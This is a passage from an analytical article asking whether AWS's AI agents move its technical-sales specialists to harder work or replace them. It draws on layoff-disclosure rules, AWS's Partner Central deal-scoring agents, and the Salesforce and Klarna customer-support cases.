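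Employers can also leave the box empty in good faith. New York added it without amending the law, so lawyers disagree about how binding it is. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) treats the answer as compulsory, while National Law Review notes that employers may wonder whether it is optional. Employers may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only cause. A company that cut jobs because it expected an agent to be ready in six months could decide that no technology had contributed yet.

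The form also misses many layoffs. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, a New York employer must file only if it plans to lay off at least 25 full-time workers who make up a third of the staff at one location, or 250 in total. AWS's specialists work in many places, so the state's form covers only some of them. Amazon's answer covered everyone in the notice, most of whom probably did not work in technical sales.

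An empty box is weak evidence against automation if employers rarely admit to it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that automation contributed to a layoff, and that employers whose layoffs involved it would admit it one time in ten. An empty box then lowers the chance only to about 47%. If half of those employers would admit it, the chance falls to 33%, but so high a rate is hard to believe after 750 notices without a single mark. A marked box would have been strong evidence, since an employer gains little from falsely reporting automation.

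Other disclosure rules are coming. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would make many businesses with more than 50 employees report every year on how AI affects their hiring, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August. Connecticut's new law, which took effect in October, also links layoff notices to AI. In California, where Amazon has also filed layoff notices, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on September 30 that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff (Littler, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, 2026). The law takes effect in July 2027, too late for the cuts discussed here, and employers will still decide what caused a layoff.

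## Whether the remaining staff move to harder work

Most AWS specialists probably kept their jobs through the January layoffs. McNamee reported that AWS told The Information it wanted to free workers from repetitive tasks so they could do higher-level work, and that it wasn't trying to replace them with AI. For a specialist, that would mean fewer quick questions from sellers and more time on problems like the bank's encryption design.

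AWS could keep all its specialists, who would spend the hours the agent saves on harder projects. It could also keep fewer of them, who would do the harder projects that the whole group used to share. In either case, the specialists could spend part of the saved time checking the agent's answers.

Suppose 100 specialists each have 10 hours of quick questions and 30 hours of harder work a week. Under the same assumptions as before, the agent saves each specialist 4.2 hours a week, or 2.7 if they also check all its answers.

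| | Specialists | Weekly hours of harder work per person | Weekly hours of harder work in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 100 | 30.0 | 3,000 |
| Same staff | 100 | 34.2 | 3,420 |
| Same staff, checking every answer | 100 | 32.7 | 3,270 |
| Ten fewer specialists | 90 | 33.6 | 3,020 |
| Ten fewer, checking every answer | 90 | 31.9 | 2,870 |

In every case with the agent, each remaining specialist does more hard work than before. AWS's statement could therefore be true of the people who stay even if it had dismissed a tenth of the group. The cases differ more for customers, who would get 14% more expert help if AWS kept the same staff. With ten fewer specialists, they would get almost exactly as much help as before, and less if the remaining 90 also checked answers.

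AWS could settle the question with a few figures from its own records. The most useful would be the number of specialists in each field before and after AWS introduced the agent, because the total would stay the same if AWS lost ten encryption specialists and gained ten AI specialists. The number of customers per specialist would also help, but it could rise without any cuts, because a growing business usually has more customers. In one quarter AWS's sales were 28% higher than a year before, according to CRN's *AWS Launches AI Agents On Partner Central*. Hours of specialist time per customer would be a better measure. AWS would also have to record how long specialists spend correcting the agent, since it could easily count that work as part of their general duty to share knowledge.

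Some of the vacancies are public, but an advertisement for difficult work doesn't show whether the job is new or replaces someone who left. A company with a smaller team of specialists would post much the same advertisement. Nickelsburg's account of shrinking teams at Amazon seems more like fewer people doing more work than staff moving to harder work, though it may not apply to AWS.

### The Partner Central agents

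AWS has published much more about a similar change in how it works with partners. These are outside firms that sell AWS services jointly with AWS staff, such as a consultancy that moves a bank's databases or a reseller that sets up backups for small shops. A partner records each possible deal in Partner Central, AWS's website for partners, and can ask AWS's sellers to help win it.

Partners sent AWS millions of these deal records in 2025, almost double the number of the year before, Matt Yanchyshyn of AWS said in Channel Insider's *AWS Brings AI Sales Agents to Partner Central* (2026). Most lacked critical information, and AWS's staff spent hours chasing it. flashdba's *How to Co-Sell With AWS*, a practitioner's guide, says the most common way for a partner to fail is to submit many poor deals, after which AWS accepts fewer of them and the partner's contacts there lose interest.

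AWS released the Partner Central agents on March 16, 2026, and they are very probably the second agent in The Information's report of March 24. EMARKETER's account of that report described an agent that AWS had introduced the week before and that could update customer records after meetings. The date and the function both fit, but EMARKETER's description suggests a tool for AWS's own sales teams, while the Partner Central agents mainly serve the partners' salespeople.

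After a customer meeting, a partner's salesperson can give the agent notes, a transcript or emails. The agent picks out details such as what the customer needs and when they expect to buy, and fills in the deal record. According to AWS (2026), since May the agent has also been able to start a new record from a document or a short conversation and suggest improvements to a poor description of the customer's problem. It creates the record only after the partner approves, as AWS explains in its sales guide for partners.

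The agent also monitors existing deals. A partner can ask which ones need attention or are close to a deadline. Early testers liked that it detected when a deal's recorded stage was wrong, such as a hypothetical deal still listed as a first contact when the customer was already running a trial.

Partners used to do a lot of searching to request funding. AWS helps pay for some projects, such as moves from a customer's own data centre, and each funding programme has its own conditions. The agent compares the deal with those conditions, points out what is missing and drafts a request, which the partner reviews before submitting it. Justin Copie, who runs the partner firm Innovative Solutions, told CRN that this made funding "part of how deals get closed" rather than something that came afterwards. Julia Chen, an AWS vice president, estimated in the same article that the agents could cut administrative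 time by more than 40%, though partners spend much of that time.

AWS's staff should save time too. Early testers had fewer exchanges about funding with the AWS managers who look after them. Yanchyshyn said the agents "free up our teams to focus on strategic work", which is nearly what AWS said about its specialists eight days later. To support his claim, he said a related agent that matches customers with partners had led to 15% higher win rates and 44% faster sales. Those figures measure deals, so they don't show what AWS's staff did with any time they saved.

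The agents may also have let AWS avoid hiring. Suppose partners sent one million deals in 2024 and two million in 2025, and 60% of them needed an hour of follow-up. That work would have occupied about 300 full-time staff in the first year and 600 in the second. If an agent handled the extra follow-up, AWS could avoid hiring 300 people while the existing 300 kept doing the same work. The same could happen with technical questions, and then nobody would lose a job to the agent or move to harder work.

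The partner's salesperson does much of the checking in this system by approving new records and reviewing funding requests. This makes sense because the salesperson was at the meeting and knows the deal. A seller who asks the specialist-knowledge agent about encryption usually can't check the reply from their own knowledge, so specialists may have to do more of that checking.

### How AWS has sorted deals since June

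On June 16, 2026, AWS began using the agent to sort deals by how much human help they get. AWS (2026) calls a deal "field-engaged" when an AWS sales team works on it directly with the partner. In an "agent-engaged" deal, the agent helps the partner improve the deal record, which can bring in an AWS team later. A "partner-led" deal belongs to the partner, and the agent supplies sales material and information about the customer.

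The class depends partly on the Opportunity Quality Score, which runs from 0 to 100. AWS's developer documentation page *OpportunityQuality* defines the score by how complete the record is and by "sales methodology criteria", which it doesn't explain. Thayer and Kandaswamy, in *Sell smarter with AWS*, call the score "a key input" to the sorting, so there must be others. They advise partners to describe what the customer wants to achieve, list the AWS services involved, keep the expected revenue and next steps current, and name the right salesperson. AWS recalculates the score whenever the partner improves the record, and its sellers can see the score.

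Wyra's *The AWS Opportunity Quality Score, explained* contrasts this with most of the programme's history, when a person at AWS read the deals that partners shared. Wyra sells software that helps partners prepare such deals. With millions of deals a year, AWS staff were probably no longer reading all of them carefully by 2025.

In a hypothetical small deal, a reseller wants to move an accounting firm's backups to AWS for $300 a month. It uploads its meeting notes, and the agent produces a complete record with the customer's problem, the right storage service and a start date. The score is probably high. But the firm needs nothing unusual, and $3,600 a year would hardly pay for an AWS seller's time. AWS's sales guide also lists deal size among the criteria for deals that partners share with its sellers. The reseller would most likely lead the deal itself, using the agent's material and never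 speaking to anyone at AWS.

The large deal is the bank's database, worth perhaps $2 million a year to AWS. A consultancy's salesperson, in a hurry, writes only "database migration" and lists no AWS services. Despite its size, the deal could get a low score and be marked agent-engaged, with a list of suggestions. The salesperson then adds that the bank needs dedicated hardware for its encryption keys, names CloudHSM and the key management service, and enters the date of the next meeting with the bank's auditors. The score rises, the deal becomes field-engaged, and it gets an AWS seller who can call in an encryption specialist.

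In this example, people end up on the harder deal only because the salesperson went back and finished the record. The score measures how well a partner has described a deal, and a simple deal is often easier to describe well. If size counts for less than the sales guide suggests, the accounting firm could get an AWS sales team while the bank waits. Wyra similarly objects that an agent can't tell from a sparse record that a deal is the partner's best of the quarter, though a manager who knows the partner might. Wyra admits that it benefits if readers agree, but the objection is fair because AWS itself bases the score partly on completeness.

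The security company WatchGuard is happier with the change. Danny Banks, one of its directors, praised the "right level of AWS engagement" in a comment that Thayer and Kandaswamy published, and was pleased that AWS didn't take over customers from WatchGuard's resellers. AWS chose the comment, so his praise is weak evidence. He also said that working more closely with AWS's sellers "remains our ultimate objective", so even a satisfied partner sees the agent as a way to reach them.

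AWS has shown that it can formally divide work between people and software. Testing whether its people moved to harder deals would require the number of deals in each class and the number of staff working on them, before and after June. AWS gave neither figure when it announced the change.

### Salesforce

Two other companies have gone further than AWS and reported some results, though in customer support, where questions are usually simpler. Salesforce, which sells CRM software, began using its own AI agent, Agentforce, on its help site in early 2025. Salesforce says that within a few months the agent had handled 2.6 million conversations and resolved 63% of them, and that customers were about as satisfied as with human staff.

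Martin's *Half of Salesforce's 9,000 Customer Support Agents Could be "Redeployed"* reported that Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, expected about half of the company's 9,000 support staff to move to other roles, such as finding new business for the sales team. Benioff later said that support headcount had fallen to about 5,000, according to Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce*. According to NewsNation's *AI has enabled Salesforce to slash 4K support roles*, a spokesperson said Salesforce was no longer actively refilling support engineers' jobs and had moved "hundreds" of employees to areas such as sales and professional services. In its own account from April 2026, Salesforce still put the number of employees moved in the hundreds.

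If "hundreds" means 500, about one in eight of the 4,000 lost support jobs ended with the worker moving to another job at Salesforce. Even 999 would be only about a quarter, and Benioff had spoken of 4,500 people. Salesforce doesn't say how many of the others resigned without being replaced and how many it dismissed.

The moves Salesforce describes on its own website went well, but the company picked the examples. Kristen Chuck, who had spent more than eight years in technical support, now works between customers and the people who develop the product. Ankita Piludaria moved to contract renewals, where she had to learn about pricing and revenue targets from scratch. Her technical knowledge helped when customers said they were leaving because of a technical fault. Her new job sounds more like a different kind of work than harder work.

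The people who stayed in support at Salesforce may come closer to the move to harder work that AWS promised. Salesforce says it is shifting resources from fixing problems to preventing them, for instance by helping new customers set up their systems properly. This work is more demanding, but Salesforce made the change with little more than half its former support staff, so fewer people seem to be doing the harder work.

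Benioff has since distinguished between support and sales. In May 2026, he said Salesforce was hiring mostly in sales and had kept its engineering staff at about 15,000 for around two years because AI made engineers more productive. *As AI slashes white-collar jobs* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes his explanation that agents "can qualify, they can provide service" but don't quite do the selling. AWS's specialists do some of each. Telling a seller whether a database encrypts its backups is close to service, while getting a bank's security and database teams to agree on a design is much closer to selling.

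### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, relied heavily on AI in customer service and then partly reversed that decision. It launched an assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. In its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, about two thirds of Klarna's chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved the company $60 million, CX Dive reported.

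A figure like 853 is presumably an estimate of jobs based on the number of conversations, not a count of people who left. Klarna's total staff did fall, from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* attributes the drop to a hiring freeze and people leaving voluntarily, though CX Dive also mentions layoffs. Average pay rose by nearly 60%, and Klarna paid for some of that with the savings. This may mean that the remaining staff do more valuable work, but the average would also have risen without any pay rises if the jobs that disappeared were mostly low-paid.

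Klarna later scaled back its plans to replace human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said the company had "overpivoted" on AI. Sacra describes human support at Klarna as a premium service for difficult cases and paying members, and says Klarna was testing an "Uber-like" staffing model in which people work when demand is high. Those agents do get the harder cases, as AWS says its specialists will, but their jobs may be less secure than the old ones. AWS has made a promise only about the kind of work its specialists will do.

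Klarna has brought back human agents, but its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, expected the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, Fortune (2026) reported in February. He expected to do this without layoffs because about 20% of employees leave each year. At that rate, Klarna would fall below 2,000 in two years if it replaced nobody, so his forecast leaves room to replace up to about half of the people who leave.

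Klarna's latest results are good but don't show who handles its support, because it could have achieved them with either more human agents or fewer. Revenue grew by 27% and operating costs by 16% in the second quarter of 2026, and Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) partly credits AI with keeping costs down. In the third quarter, revenue was $1.01 billion and the loss shrank, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026).

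### Why technical sales may turn out differently

Thousands of Klarna customers who ask about a late refund probably need the same answer, while few AWS customers need exactly the same combination of encryption rules as a given bank. An agent can answer the common questions at AWS, but those fill only part of a specialist's week. AWS would therefore have trouble cutting its specialists by nearly half, as Salesforce did in support, without dropping some of the harder work.

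Saved time is also worth more in sales than in support. Once a support agent has fixed a customer's problem, an extra hour with that customer may bring in nothing, so the company is tempted to use the saved time to cut costs. An extra hour from a specialist could help win a contract. A specialist with base pay of around $200,000 who helps AWS win the bank's $2 million a year would probably be a bargain. This is the best reason to believe AWS's promise, and it fits Salesforce's decision to shrink support and expand sales. But it depends on there being enough difficult deals. If AWS's specialists already see every large customer who wants them, the saved hours won't bring in much.

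If AWS let too many specialists go, it would also take longer to notice the mistake, because people discover bad technical advice more slowly than bad support answers. Klarna changed course less than two years after launching its assistant. By the time AWS noticed, those specialists might well be working for Microsoft or Google.

### Where call-centre workers went

The widest evidence on what happens to people who leave support work comes from *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026. It reports that call-centre employment worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak and has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, though that doesn't prove chatbots caused it.

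Revelio Labs also found that, of the call-centre workers in middle-income countries who moved to other jobs, only 10.8% reached technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, even though the number of better-paid office jobs in these countries was still growing.

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to J.C. Punongbayan's *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). The industry includes IT and other office services as well as call centres, so it can grow while call centres worldwide shrink. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Fortune (2026) that companies can hire across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle.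 Some support jobs may therefore be moving abroad while software takes over others.

AWS's specialists have much better prospects than most call-centre workers because they have years of technical experience and high salaries. More than a tenth of them should find good jobs. Revelio's figures are more useful as a reason to doubt that people generally move up when software takes over routine work. Most of the call-centre workers who moved did not move up, and technical support, one of the better jobs on Revelio's list, is the kind of job that Salesforce stopped refilling.

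AWS hires specialists who already have years of technical experience, and people presumably gain some of it by answering easier questions. If the agent answers those questions instead, AWS will need another way to train people to handle the hard ones. Punongbayan also sees entry-level work as the main challenge for the Philippines.
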